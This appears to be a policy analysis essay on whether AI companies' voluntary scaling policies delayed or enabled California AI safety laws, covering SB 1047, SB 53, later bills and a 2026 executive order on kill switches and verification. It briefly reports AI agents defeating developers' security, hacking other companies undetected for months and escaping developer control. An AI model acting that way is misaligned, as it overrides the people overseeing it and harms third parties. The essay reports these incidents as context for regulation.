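In August 2024, both chambers in California passed SB 1047, which included a legal duty not to release unreasonably dangerous models. This is the best evidence against the premise that scaling policies absorbed the demand for strong law, at least among legislators, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies and sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

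Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, citing its coverage and the evidence behind it rather than the companies' own policies. A critic could reply that a safety bill is easier to veto when companies say they are already being careful. That is plausible, but no public document shows that such assurances influenced him.

The veto of SB 1047 helps explain why SB 53 was weaker. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 based on recommendations from the working group Newsom had convened. Scaling policies may have had some influence at that stage, because the group wanted to build on companies' best practices. But even without scaling policies, Wiener would have known that the governor would reject a bill like SB 1047.

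After SB 53, California's officials kept proposing more.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Where it stands in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The state approves independent verification organisations, which developers may hire | Law since September; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and meet standards of independence | Law since September; standards apply from 2029 |
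| Newsom's order of 18 September | Agencies study tougher rules for frontier developers | Recommendations published in November; none is law |
| Becker's pacing bill | Adds transparency and safeguards against fast-growing capabilities | Announced on 4 December; no vote yet |

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives Newsom's reasons for acting. He cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He also mentioned calls from within the industry to slow down. He asked state agencies to study four changes:

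- placing outside verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control

The proposal to verify frameworks builds on SB 53, because there would be little to verify if the law had not required companies to write them. This supports the idea that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. The kill switch, however, comes from an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

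The recommendations went further than Newsom had asked. His order considered letting verification organisations decide which standards were adequate, but the proposals he published in November give that job to the state. The cap on AI that designs its own successors was also not among the four changes. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state could use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

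The incidents are the obvious reason Newsom may have changed his mind, but Johnson also notes that many people expect him to run for president and that he promoted the plan on a visit to Washington. Newsom contrasted it with the "voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington", so by late 2026 he was treating reliance on companies' promises as grounds for attacking an opponent. It seems unlikely that such promises still reassured him.

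Legislators were moving in the same direction. On 27 October an Assembly committee held a hearing on the results of SB 53, where its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Lawmakers also asked AI companies to help write the new rules, which gives companies another chance to shape them. Anthropic had told Newsom in a letter that month that courts should be able to block AI that poses severe risks. In 2024 it had objected to letting the Attorney General seek a court order before harm occurred, so its position seems to have moved too.

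Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced a bill meant to make safety keep pace with AI's capabilities. Three days later, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported on a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Karnofsky had seen almost no appetite for slowing AI down when he wrote to Habryka, but within the year a state senator had proposed a moratorium and members of Congress had drafted a bill that would let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

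This does not show that Habryka's plan would have worked in 2023 or that if-then commitments worked as intended. The proposals came after AI agents had broken out of their developers' control, and campaigners had no such incidents to point to three years earlier. Advocates of if-then commitments expected test results to warn governments before any harm occurred, but in California the harm prompted officials to act.

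Critics have a stronger case when they complain about delay. According to Moses, a California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, unless two thirds of legislators vote to speed it up or the state finds another route. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from 2028. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026. Even if California now enacts much of what Newsom vetoed, it will have gone about two years without those rules, although the veto caused that gap more directly than any scaling policy did.

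### What the order of events can and cannot show

The events in California show that scaling policies did not make it impossible for a legislature to pass strong bills. They cannot show what would have happened without the policies, because there is no comparable case without them. The EU is the closest comparison, but it regulates many kinds of products more readily than the United States does, so its stricter AI requirements may have little to do with when companies made their promises.

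The absence of a strong American law is also weak evidence that scaling policies prevented one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a law had a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2026 without scaling policies and a 5% chance with them. The critics would then be right that the policies halved the chance. But the absence of a strong law would have been 90% likely without the policies and 95% likely with them, so observing it should barely change anyone's mind.

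Whether the policies did harm overall would then depend on how much one values laws like SB 53. Suppose a strong law is worth 100, and scaling policies raise the chance of getting only a modest law from 40% to 70%.

| Value of a modest law | Expected value without scaling policies | Expected value with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 5 + 14 = 19 |
| 10 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

If a modest law is worth 20, scaling policies helped slightly, and if it is worth 10, they did harm. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the policies because they value a modest law differently. Karnofsky acknowledged something similar to Habryka, saying that on some views of the risk, one might consider all the progress on testing and transparency worthless. A commenter on Moses's overview holds roughly that view, expecting even binding safety requirements to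 be only a minor obstacle when the real need is to slow training down.

Letters or staff notes from 2023 and 2024 showing that officials dropped licensing because companies had scaling policies would strongly support the critics, and would be more informative than the outcome alone. Blumenthal's and Hawley's offices would be a sensible place to look. SB 53 provides the opposite kind of evidence, since its findings cite the companies' practice as a reason to make it compulsory. But SB 53 is a modest law, so its findings cannot show that a stronger one was never available.

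California's next session could provide better evidence about the present. If companies cite their scaling policies or the White House accord as reasons to reject Becker's bill, and legislators accept that argument, voluntary rules will have visibly forestalled a law. If legislators instead take capability thresholds and safeguards from the published frameworks and make them binding, that would support the claim that the policies are prototypes for regulation. A law that limits training or self-improvement without using the companies' tests would suggest that Habryka was right that governments have little need for if-then commitments. It would support his claim about 2023 only if it also passed without the help of another incident.
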